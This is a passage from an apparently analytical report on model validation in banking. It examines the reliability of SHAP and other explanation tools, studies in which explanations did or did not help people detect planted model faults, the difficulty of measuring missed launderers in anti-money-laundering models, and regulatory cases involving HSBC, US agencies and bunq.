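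The authors are independent researchers and the paper is a preprint, but they had the proof checked by computer, and the core argument is simple enough to follow by hand. Most of the work is done by the assumption that the features are interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, for which SHAP might name either as the top driver about half the time, depending on the seed. That is a fair description of true twins. It does not describe the Taiwanese credit limit, which kept first place almost every time. In their own survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had some unstable rankings, which also means that the rest had none that the survey could detect. (It was a small enough test to miss many.)

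Their formulas also suggest how strongly two features must be correlated before the damage becomes serious. In a simplified boosted model, the feature that training happens to favour gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the feature it is correlated with, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 1.04, at 0.8 it is 2.8, and at 0.9 it is 5.3. If this is even roughly right, the typical correlation in the Bank of England simulation was almost harmless, and the few strongly correlated pairs did most of the harm. The formula had to be adjusted to fit the experiments, so a validator should not use it to set a limit on correlation.

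Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging their SHAP values. They report that this reduces reversals to below 1% and that interchangeable features come out as ties. They also offer a quicker check that needs only five models. For each pair of features, the validator calculates the difference in importance in each model, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the order of the two features is not reliable.

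The paper understates a drawback of averaging. The bank makes its lending decisions with one model, while an average over 25 models describes the training procedure. If the model in use relies more on debt-to-income ratio than on income, the average will still show the two tied, and the validator will learn nothing about what happens when the bank changes how it calculates the ratio. The average is better for judging whether the development process is sound, but the single ranking, though unstable, is still the relevant one for understanding what the live model does.

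Different tools also disagree when applied to the same model. On a public dataset of German borrowers, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, while LIME shared only six of them. The agreement among the SHAP versions is weak evidence that they are right, because they share most of their method and would share its errors.

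### How much of the gap is lack of method

The best expert, with full access to a bank's boosted credit model, would use these tools much better than many validators do. She would know which version of SHAP the software computes, rank reasons for rejection by positive values, measure the correlations, group the features and retrain the model a few times. These methods are published and the bank's staff could learn them, so this part of the competence gap is a lack of skill. Blattner and Spiess's results give a rough idea of how much this skill helps. For the same models and applicants, a good choice of tool left 4% of rejections poorly explained and a bad one left 28%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

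The validator would still be unable to say which of two near-duplicate features matters more in a way that holds after retraining. That question often has no answer, so it would be a little misleading to call this a missing technique. Asking how much the whole group matters, such as all the repayment history features together, usually does have an answer. Other limits seem more like a true lack of method. Nobody has a practical way to compute conditional SHAP reliably for hundreds of features. And because a SHAP value folds every interaction into one number per feature, a validator can't use a ranking to rule out strange combinations of features somewhere in the model.

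No study has measured how much of the gap comes from validators' lack of skill and how much from a lack of adequate methods. For boosted credit models, the evidence suggests that most errors in reading explanation tools come from lack of skill. Adequate methods seem to be missing mainly for ranking correlated features precisely and for guaranteeing that a model has no fault. Missing methods may be a bigger problem for fraud models, which often count a customer's transactions over the last hour, day and week. These features overlap because each longer period includes the shorter ones, and the tests on credit models can't show how much that matters.

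LIME, permutation importance and the general version of SHAP need only a way to submit inputs and read scores, so a bank could run them on a vendor's fraud score without seeing the code, if the contract allowed many thousands of queries. The bank couldn't retrain the vendor's model to see whether the ranking of inputs holds, so it would have to ask the vendor to run that test.

The tools can still help validators find questions to ask the developer. Interventional SHAP suits this well because a large value means that the model uses the feature, whatever its exact rank. Partial dependence plots can reveal a relationship that runs in the wrong direction on average. Running the same tool on the same customers before and after retraining can show that a model has changed even when its accuracy has not, provided that the validator knows how much the ranking varies when only the random seed changes.

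A validator who files a SHAP chart as evidence should record the SHAP version, the customers used for comparison, the correlations among the top features, and how many retrained models gave the same feature ranking.

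## Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults

Even an accurate chart from an explanation tool is useful to a validator only if it helps them see what is wrong with the model. Experiments on people have measured whether they feel they understand a model, whether they can predict its output, and whether they detect that it is wrong. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only the third is validation.

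Suppose a bank fills in missing ages with the average, 38, and most of the customers whose ages were missing repaid. A model trained on these records will treat 38-year-olds as unusually safe. A validator could look at a chart of risk by age, feel sure they read it correctly, predict that the next 38-year-old will get a good score, and still approve the model.

### Planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted this kind of error in public census data used to train a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They gave 10% of the high earners the average age of 38. They also split one kind of employer into three categories with different names, included education twice, and sorted weekly working hours into arbitrary bands. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a finished model. Five had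 SHAP charts of a boosted model, and six had an inherently interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

The researchers asked how features such as age related to income. They counted a fault as found if the answer contained any confusion, any suspicion or a wish for more tests. Even by this generous standard, participants found an average of only 2.5 out of six issues, and two of the six weren't hidden in the data. For one of these, the researchers asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and ten people saw the problem. For the other, they asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people, and eight participants recognised that this couldn't be done effectively. The other four faults were planted in the data, and participants found them in 11 of 44 possible cases.

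On average, the participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed a fault in the model, which treated 38-year-olds as likely high earners, but the participant took the chart as a sign that nothing was wrong. Another participant ran a separate test on the data, got the same answer as SHAP and was satisfied, although a fault in the data will usually affect a second analysis of the same data too.

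*Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists. It is a Delft master's thesis written within a research programme at the Dutch bank ING. The model used data on applicants for credit lines secured on their homes to predict whether they would repay within two years. The table shows how many people noticed each of the four faults planted in both studies.

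| Planted fault | Kaur and colleagues, 11 people | Baghele, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Values replaced with the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| The same feature included twice | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary bands | 3 | 1 |

The data scientists in the Delft study did much better on the replaced values, which produced a sharp spike in one of the curves. On the other three faults they did slightly worse, with 4 finds out of a possible 30 compared with 7 out of 33. These faults are less visible on a chart. When a feature appears twice, for example, the tool may divide its importance between the copies, so neither looks odd.

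Five of Baghele's ten participants noticed something suspicious at some point but ignored it or didn't investigate. One called the spike interesting and wondered aloud why it happened, then gave the top rating of 7 both for understanding the chart and for finding it reasonable.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using screenshots of the same models and tools. Roughly half of the respondents saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared at the top. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to deploy it and found the explanations just as reasonable.

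Baghele's participants were far more cautious, with an average readiness rating of 2.85 out of 7. But the thesis reports that their reasons were low accuracy, no view of how the features correlated, and charts they didn't fully understand, none of which was a planted fault. A validator who rejects a model for an unrelated reason protects the bank for a while, but the developer may then improve the accuracy and resubmit the model with the faults still in place.

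Neither study had a comparison group without the tools, so they can't show whether the charts helped or hindered. They do provide evidence of over-trust, because people with machine learning experience, full access to the data and a chart missed most of the planted faults and still felt that they understood what they were looking at.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether a simpler model helps people find faults. The 3,800 participants, members of the public recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers either displayed or hid its coefficients. For almost all the apartments, both models gave the same rounded price, so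 differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model did best, because they could work out the answer from the $350,000 it added per bathroom and the $1,000 it added per square foot. Those who could see all eight coefficients did worst.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the price. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that seeing the two-feature model improved people's predictions of its output by about 0.9 of a standard deviation, while seeing coefficients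 worsened their correction of the mistake by about 0.2.

The harm appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, the harm was about 0.35 of a standard deviation, but it almost disappeared when a red message warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

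The Prudential Regulation Authority defines interpretability by how easily people can predict a model's output. By that definition, the visible two-feature model was the most interpretable of the four versions, yet its users corrected less of the error than people who saw only the price. When a bank rates a model as highly interpretable, that rating is therefore not evidence that reviewers will spot its faults.

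Working out a model's output by hand also becomes impossible as the model grows. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the output of supposedly interpretable models, both for a given input and after a small change to it. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. A boosted model with 500 trees, each four tests deep, needs 2,000 comparisons for one applicant. Validators lose little by being unable to do this, since the bank's computer can calculate the score, but the computer can't determine whether the score is right.

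The best argument for visible models in the apartment experiments comes from how the researchers designed the experiments. They read the model's coefficients, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose the weakness. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for a fault in the model, as a validator does, while the participants judged one apartment at a time. This is only one example, and the researchers had built the model themselves, but it suggests that visibility helps people more when they are searching for faults than when they are using the output.

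### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments tested the same three fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer, mostly ones that the retailer's model had scored as too uncertain to approve or reject automatically. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the details of each transaction, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed six features and marked whether each raised or lowered the risk. It was generated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool for explaining models made of decision trees.

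Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version of the earlier experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, with 500 transactions in each condition, up from 200 or 300. They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. They also measured the revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn.

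| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 | 12% |
| With score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 | 24% |
| With score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 | 27% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 | 33% |
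| With score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 | 36% |
| With score and random features | not tested | 83% | 9.0% | 56 | similar to score alone |
| With score and irrelevant details | not tested | 81% | 9.7% | 62 | similar to score alone |

(The last three columns come from the larger experiment.)

In the first experiment, the analysts were most accurate with neither a score nor an explanation. Adding the score lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding explanations appeared to restore 6 to 9 of those points. The recovery could be due to chance, and the evidence for the initial drop is also weak (p = 0.08). The researchers also chose a sample in which half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with the usual rate of about 15%. Analysts who expected the usual rate would have approved too many, and even in the best condition they caught little more than a third of the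 fraud.

With the usual rate restored, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations then slowed them down by 6 to 16 seconds per decision without detectably improving their decisions. Genuine explanations did no better than fake ones. The analysts rated the information in the fake explanations as much worse, but their decisions hardly changed.

The genuine explanations did make them feel more certain. LIME produced the greatest certainty and the greatest loss of revenue, though the difference in revenue could be due to chance. LIME was also the tool that did little better than random in Blattner and Spiess's tests on credit models. In the first experiment, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter the most useful but were least accurate when using it, again by a margin that could be due to chance. A bank would learn little about which tool improves its staff's decisions by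 asking them which one they like.

The accuracy figures in the larger experiment can mislead. When 15% of transactions are fraudulent, someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used lost revenue, because missing a fraud usually costs more than blocking a genuine customer.

Five hundred transactions contain only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight frauds, which is too small to support a conclusion. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanations do moderate harm or some good. The order of the conditions is also a problem, because SHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, and the researchers suspect the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as they went along.

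The analysts judged transactions and were not asked whether the model was sound. Still, the results are relevant to how validators interpret the rate at which staff override a model, which is one of their usual signals. If explanations make staff more certain but no more accurate, a fall in overrides after the bank installs an explanation tool is not evidence that the model has improved.

### Ready-made charts

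The experiment closest to validation is in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), because it tested judgements about a model and had a comparison group without explanation tools. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 119 machine learning practitioners. The practitioners explored the same census data, in which the researchers had again set some ages to 38 and included education twice, and answered questions about the data and the model. Some had ready-made charts, either from SHAP or from an inherently interpretable model. Others had interactive dashboards, and the comparison group had only a boosted model and a coding notebook.

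Practitioners with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time as the comparison group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People using the dashboards also gave inaccurate answers, found the work more effortful and rated the tools as harder to use, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to encourage more careful thought. The researchers think people stop once they have an answer that is good enough, and a chart immediately gives them a plausible one.

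The experiment mainly compared people who received an explanation with people who had to build their own, and those who built their own did better. This comparison group also had information about how the model worked, including code that listed the most important features, but they had to produce any plots themselves. They could also search for other tools or run their own statistical tests. The result therefore does not show that explanations themselves do harm.

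A bank validator who starts from the developer's SHAP chart resembles the practitioners who answered quickly and less accurately, while one who first examines the data and decides what the chart should look like is closer to the comparison group. The third apartment experiment also supports forming a view first, since seeing the coefficients did no measurable harm to people who had already committed to an estimate. Asking validators to write down their expectations before opening the developer's chart would take little effort, though none of these researchers tested it on validators.

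The 17% measures accuracy on a set of questions, not the number of faults found. Each of the five conditions had only about 24 people, and Kaur and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other tasks, settings or people.

### An hour in a study and weeks in a bank

The subjects of these studies were data scientists, fraud analysts and members of the public. None of the studies set out to recruit bank validators. Baghele interviewed four people before the main exercise, and one of them, the closest to a validator in any of the studies, spoke of "validating models" for customer interactions. That person didn't take part in the search for planted faults, but all four said they had trouble understanding the output of explanation tools.

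Validators might do better than the subjects did. They expect to find faults because that is their job, while Kaur and colleagues' participants were answering questions about income. Validators also have far more time. Baghele, whose sessions lasted about an hour, acknowledges that the same work takes days in practice. In a review that lasts weeks, a validator can ask the developer why risk changes so sharply at one age, or ask the lending team whether the change makes sense. Four of the ten data scientists said they would want to consult the business, but they had nobody to consult during the exercise.

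There are also reasons to expect worse results in a bank. Both planted-fault studies asked about each affected feature by name, so participants knew where to look. A validator reviewing a model with 300 features has to choose which curves to open. The planted faults were also fairly crude, and a developer has an interest in presenting the model well. A validator's success rate could therefore be above or below the roughly 25% to 33% in the two studies, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for banks.

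### Would training help?

The planted-fault studies seem to show a lack of skill, which training could fix. The participants had full access to the data and the model, and the spike in the age curve was visible to anyone who opened the chart. Few of Kaur and colleagues' participants could accurately describe what the charts displayed, despite having a tutorial. Some of Baghele's participants hadn't read the tutorial.

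Some evidence supports training. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less willing to accept a model with nonsensical explanations. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper, introduced another explanation tool and tested it with ten machine learning practitioners. Most could use the tool to answer questions, but they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was before the model saw any data. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. This suggests that people need teaching, but it doesn't show that teaching helps them find faults.

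In the 2024 experiment, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools didn't protect people from settling for a plausible answer, and neither did a more accurate idea of how their tool worked. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. These exploratory results show only an association, and people who found the task hard may simply have worked more carefully. But they suggest that a course on reading SHAP charts could fail if it left validators more confident but no more sceptical.

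Experience is also a poor substitute for training here, because a data scientist may spend ten years building models and never practise looking for reasons to reject one. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment is a better guide to what useful training might contain, because it directed people to the unusual feature of the case and they then corrected the model more. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a validator would have to learn to find such cases, for example by looking for combinations of features that were rare in the training data.

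None of these studies trained some participants, left others untrained and compared the faults each group found. A bank could do this fairly cheaply by planting faults in retired credit models, training half of its validators to look for faults of that kind, and giving both groups two weeks and ordinary access to the developer. Some of the models should have no planted faults, because otherwise a validator who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

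## Fraud and money-laundering models in use

Retired credit models suit that exercise because the bank already knows which borrowers defaulted. With a retired money-laundering model, it would know only which customers its investigators had found suspicious. Not knowing who actually laundered money affects how developers train these models, how validators test them and how much anyone can conclude from the results.

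### Suspicion in place of an outcome

Developers need labeled past cases to train a model. For credit models, they label old loans as repaid or defaulted. For fraud models, they label payments by whether the customer later disputed them. For money-laundering models, they usually have nothing better than the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that the bank files with the authorities, so they assign a 1 to customers whom investigators reported and a 0 to everyone else.

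Some of the zero labels belong to customers whom an investigator examined and cleared, but most belong to customers nobody examined, because the old system never raised an alert on them. A launderer in this unexamined group is labelled honest in the training data, so the model learns to give low scores to people who behave the same way. The validator's held-back data are labelled the same way, so when the model misses an unexamined launderer, the test counts the low score as correct.

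Fraud models avoid most of this problem because victims supply the labels. A victim's complaint can also expose a launderer, since the stolen money has to go into someone's account. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a taskforce, founded in 2017, through which banks learn of accounts connected with crimes under police investigation. A validator could look up the score the model gave each account before the police named it. This would test the model against outcomes that the bank's own investigators did not create, though it would mostly cover the proceeds of reported crimes.

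### A million customers

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its model flags 10,000 customers, including 600 of the launderers.

| | Launderers | Honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 989,600 | 990,000 |

Precision is 6% (600 of 10,000 alerts) and recall is 60% (600 of 1,000 launderers). The bank can estimate precision by investigating its alerts, but it can't calculate recall, because the 400 missed launderers are among 990,000 customers whom nobody has examined.

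Suppose a validator picks 1,000 of those customers at random and has investigators review them thoroughly. On average the sample will contain 0.4 launderers. The chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1-\frac{400}{990{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.67$$

About two times in three, then, the check finds nobody, although the model misses four launderers in ten.

If a validator reviews a sample of 1,000 unflagged customers and finds no launderers, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3 in 1,000. Among 990,000 customers, that allows for nearly 3,000 missed launderers, in which case the model would be catching only about one in six. The validator would need about 7,400 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding even one launderer. Estimating the number missed to within a quarter would take roughly 130,000 reviews, thirteen times as many as the model's own alerts require.

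These figures are also right only if investigators never make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 1% of honest customers to be suspicious, the sample of 1,000 will contain about ten false suspicions and 0.4 real cases. A validator who scaled this up to all 990,000 would conclude that the model had missed about 10,000 launderers.

### Sampling below the alert threshold

Validators can find missed launderers with fewer reviews by sampling the customers most likely to be launderers. The model gives every customer a score, and the bank investigates those above a threshold, so the validator can have investigators review some customers who scored just below it. Suppose 100 of the 400 missed launderers are among the 10,000 customers with the next-highest scores. A sample of 1,000 from that group will contain ten on average. The bank can then decide whether catching another 100 launderers is worth doubling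 its alerts.

This kind of sampling can show whether the threshold is in the right place, but it reveals little about launderers who receive low scores. In this example, 300 of the remaining 980,000 customers are such launderers. A launderer whose method never appeared in the training data is likely to be among them. A bank could therefore get good results from quarterly threshold checks without ever discovering the model's worst weakness.

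A second detection system can help the validator estimate how many launderers the model misses. Suppose the model catches 600 of the 1,000 launderers, and the bank's old rules, which are still running, catch 300. If the rules and the model work independently, the model will catch 60% of those 300, which is 180. The validator can then estimate the total number of launderers as 600 × 300 / 180 = 1,000. However, a model trained on reports that began as rule-based alerts is unlikely to be independent of the rules. If both systems catch the same 250 launderers instead of 180, the same calculation gives 720, and the validator will believe that the model misses 120 launderers when it misses 400.

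Cases that the rules catch but the model scores low are some of the best material a validator can get. The HKMA describes a regional bank that kept its older transaction monitoring running alongside a machine learning model. HSBC chose to make machine learning its main method of detection.

### HSBC and Google

The FCA found that between March 2010 and March 2018 HSBC failed to test and update the parameters of its rule-based transaction monitoring properly, or to check that the data going into it were accurate and complete. According to the FCA's formal notice, *HSBC Bank plc*, the bank had set some thresholds so that the rules could hardly ever identify anything, and it did not understand other rules that suppressed alerts. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *FCA fines HSBC £63.9m for deficient transaction monitoring controls*, adds that there were too many thresholds to test and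 that outside advisers had recommended the data checks.

Fixed rules are among the easiest detection methods to understand, so opacity does not explain these failures. HSBC had methods that would have revealed them, such as counting how often each rule produced an alert.

HSBC calls the replacement Dynamic Risk Assessment. The bank first tried it in 2019 and first used it live in the second half of 2021, for personal customers in Britain, according to *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023), a profile for the research firm Celent. Each month the British system reviews two years of transactions, 8 billion in total, across 63 million accounts. By April 2025 the system covered more than 85% of the bank's customers in Asia, according to *Shedding Light on HSBC’s Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Samtani, 2025), an interview with Olivier Franses, HSBC's head of financial crime detection for Asia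 Pacific.

#### What the companies claim

The main claim about the system has been worded in several ways. Google Cloud (2023) announced at the product's launch that HSBC could detect two to four times more "true positive risk". Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, uses the phrase "confirmed suspicious activity" instead and also reports over 60% fewer false positives. Google attributes both measurements to HSBC. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* claims that the bank finds two to four times more "financial crime".

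Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, gives the plainest version of the claim. O’Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, quotes him as saying that the bank found more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as under its rules. HSBC was therefore probably counting reports, each of which records an investigator's suspicion, and that measurement doesn't support terms as strong as "confirmed" and "financial crime".

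Two outside bodies have published accounts of the system, but neither reports a test of its own. Celent gave HSBC a model risk award in 2023. Neither company sponsored Celent's profile, but Katkov relies on HSBC for the results and reports only a "material improvement" in alerts and reports filed. The HKMA published a case study of an unnamed global bank whose figures match HSBC's, with 60% fewer false positives and two to four times more suspicious activity detected. The HKMA presents these figures as the bank's own experience.

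The claims are still worth taking seriously. Suppose the old system raised 10,000 alerts, of which 500 led to reports. Doubling the reports and cutting the 9,500 false alarms by 60% would raise the share of alerts that led to a report from 5% to about 21%, and thousands fewer customers would face needless questions. According to Katkov, HSBC also requires the model to outperform the existing system in each country before it goes live. This is a real challenger test, although the bank itself designs the test and judges the results.

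It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model. Samtani reports that HSBC also reorganised its investigations, so that one skilled investigator handles each case from beginning to end instead of passing it through several levels of staff. Better investigators might have filed more reports on the old system's alerts too. A fairer comparison would give the same investigators alerts from both systems without revealing which system had raised them. The old rules may also have been easy to outperform, although HSBC could have improved them after the period the FCA criticised.

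HSBC expects the share of alerts that lead to reports to keep rising as investigators' decisions feed back into training. A rise would show that the model is getting better at predicting what investigators report. If investigators routinely overlook some kind of laundering, the model will learn to overlook it too, and its measured performance will improve.

#### What became harder to check

Franses was unusually open about the difficulties, which matter more to validators than the headline figures. Under the old rules, missing transaction data soon caused a visible fall in alerts. The new model uses a longer history and many other features, so a customer's score can stay high when some transactions are missing. This makes the model more robust, but staff no longer notice a broken data feed from a fall in alerts. HSBC added data checks to compensate. The FCA had fined the bank partly for unchecked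 data, so a validator would have good reason to test those checks first.

HSBC also struggled to show which kinds of laundering the model covered. Money moving rapidly in and out of an account is a known warning sign, and in a rules-based system a reviewer can point to the rule that detects it, but a machine learning model has no such rule. For risks the bank had never seen among its own customers, HSBC argued to regulators that the model performed so well on known risks that it would perform well on these too.

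That argument is weak, because a model does best on the kinds of cases it was trained to find. It has some support, since Katkov reports that the system identified misuse of business loans without a model designed for that purpose. But one success, reported by the bank, doesn't show how many other unfamiliar methods went unnoticed. A more direct test would be to remove every known money mule (someone who lets criminals move money through their account) from the training data, retrain the model, and count how many mules it still finds. This would estimate how well the model detects crimes it has never seen, at least those that resemble using mules.

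HSBC also has too few customers in small countries to train local models, so, according to Samtani, it used a model trained on a similar market. The validator has just as little local data to test that model. At the rate in the invented example, a market with 20,000 customers would contain 20 launderers, and the bank might know of only a few.

### When a vendor owns the model

HSBC's system is built around Google's proprietary technology, and the bank supplies data and expertise to train and tune the models. HSBC also helped design the product, so its validators probably have more access than those at a bank that buys it today. The later buyer gets a detection figure that HSBC measured on its own customers against its own old rules. That figure may be of little use to a buyer with better rules or different customers.

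The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design and development data, to monitor the model, and to compare its outputs with outcomes, even when the vendor withholds its code and data. A bank that can't examine the design of a purchased credit score can still compare the scores with later loan defaults, but it can't check a purchased money-laundering model against outcomes in this way.

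For these models, a contract that gives validators the vendor's code would solve only part of the problem, because they also lack a method for measuring what a model misses. With the code and feature list, an expert might notice that no feature records transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and conclude that the model is likely to miss laundering through them. She still couldn't count the launderers it had missed among the bank's customers.

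### The American statement and its withdrawal

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation addressed the special features of these systems in their joint *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). Banks had complained about the 2011 guidance because they feared that "an overly mechanical application" of its principles could inhibit the use of machine learning against money laundering, according to *Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a note by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel.

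The complaint has some merit, because criminals change their methods and a bank has to change its monitoring in response. If each change needs a full validation, the bank runs an outdated system while it waits. However, the argument depends on how long validation takes and how much laundering happens during the delay. The agencies did at least seek evidence on how well the principles supported compliance, through a parallel request for comments that was open until 11 June 2021 (OCC, 2021).

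In the statement, the agencies accepted several of the banks' points. A bank could make changes that were less material without revalidation, or revalidate only the components it had changed. It did not have to repeat tests that another part of its compliance programme had already done. A simple tool that flagged cash transactions above a certain value probably did not count as a model. The agencies also recognised that most of these models are built more for coverage than for efficiency, so a bank may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer launderers. They acknowledged that the usual tests might not be possible because of "the lack of information about realized outcomes".

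The Federal Reserve and its partners still wanted validation done by people with sufficient expertise and independence, including when a bank outsources several functions to the same company. Otherwise, a vendor could validate its own product. Their statement was not legally binding, but Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a legal commentary, pointed out that the law requires a bank's monitoring to be reasonably designed. A regulator could easily decide that an untested system did not meet that requirement.

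The agencies withdrew the statement on 17 April 2026, when they replaced the general guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that no separate text on money-laundering models has taken its place. Much of the flexibility survives in general terms, because the new guidance lets validation vary with a model's purpose and the available data. But when a developer presents a high rate of suspicious activity reports as proof of accuracy, validators no longer have an official text to cite that specifically acknowledges the missing outcomes.

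The new definition of a model also gives banks an incentive to keep monitoring payments with simple fixed rules. The Federal Reserve excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so these systems may fall outside the guidance. A bank that switches to machine learning brings its system inside the guidance and takes on more expectations about validation, although the general legal duty applies in both cases. Fixed rules can still perform badly when nobody tests them, as HSBC's failures in Britain show.

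### bunq and the Dutch central bank

In 2019, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, objected as supervisor to the data-driven system that bunq, an app-based bank, used to check its customers. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose of an account before the customer starts using it, and DNB expected bunq to get this information from the customer.

bunq gave each new retail customer a "regular user profile" developed through data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* lists some of the profile's limits, including an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a maximum balance of €10,000. If a customer's behaviour stopped fitting the profile, bunq asked questions and adjusted the profile.

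According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued that a standard profile was only an assumption, so bunq learned an account's purpose after it had begun monitoring. DNB also argued that because all retail customers had the same profile, bunq couldn't tell which transactions were unusual for any of them. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal rejected both arguments on 18 October 2022. It held that the law does not prescribe how a bank must establish an account's purpose, and that a reasoned assumption can be enough to assess the risk. The second argument failed because it depended on the first.

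DNB's argument about monitoring was also technically weak. A customer who makes 400 payments a month still stands out against a shared profile with a limit of 150. A stronger objection would have been that launderers can stay within the limits. For example, a mule who received €9,000 every morning and sent it on every afternoon would make about 60 payments a month and never hold more than €10,000. Other checks at bunq might have caught this, but a supervisor could have used such cases to check whether the system worked, instead of whether bunq had asked the expected questions.

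The tribunal decided the bunq case on what the law required and what DNB could substantiate. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* quotes the Dutch judiciary's summary, which says that DNB had failed to prove the monitoring violation for existing business customers. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasises the breaches that the central bank had proved, including bunq's failure to investigate the source of customers' money. The ruling does not prove that DNB misunderstood the technology, although bunq (2022) encouraged that interpretation by calling DNB's strategy antiquated and ineffective. It also does not show how many launderers bunq's system caught.

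A bank's validators are in a better position than DNB was, because they can withhold approval until the developer shows that a model is sound, whereas DNB had to prove that bunq had broken the law. Validators who know older systems well can still learn from the case that a method can look wrong simply because it is unfamiliar. An objection is more likely to succeed if it identifies a customer whom the new system would miss.

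#### The later fine

DNB fined bunq €2.6 million on 6 May 2025 because, between January 2021 and May 2022, the bank had not adequately followed up alerts and irregularities in four high-risk customer files, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). DNB rejected bunq's objection in October, and bunq appealed on 24 November, according to a DNB update. The fine concerns what staff did after the alerts, so it does not show that DNB was right about the user profile or that anyone validated a model badly.

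One finding that matters to validators is that bunq could not explain why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not others with similar characteristics. If a bank trains a model on decisions like these, two nearly identical customers may have opposite labels, and the model will learn whatever incidental difference separates them. A validator could check for this by giving a sample of closed cases to a second investigator and measuring how often the two investigators agree. If they agree on only 70% of cases, a developer's claim of 95% accuracy is mainly evidence that the model has learned the first investigator's habits.

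### How quickly fraud models age

Fraud models have better outcome data, but fraudsters adapt to them. A fraudster finds out within seconds whether a payment went through, and can then try another amount, device or type of account. Borrowers may learn to present their applications better, but they can't run hundreds of experiments in a day.

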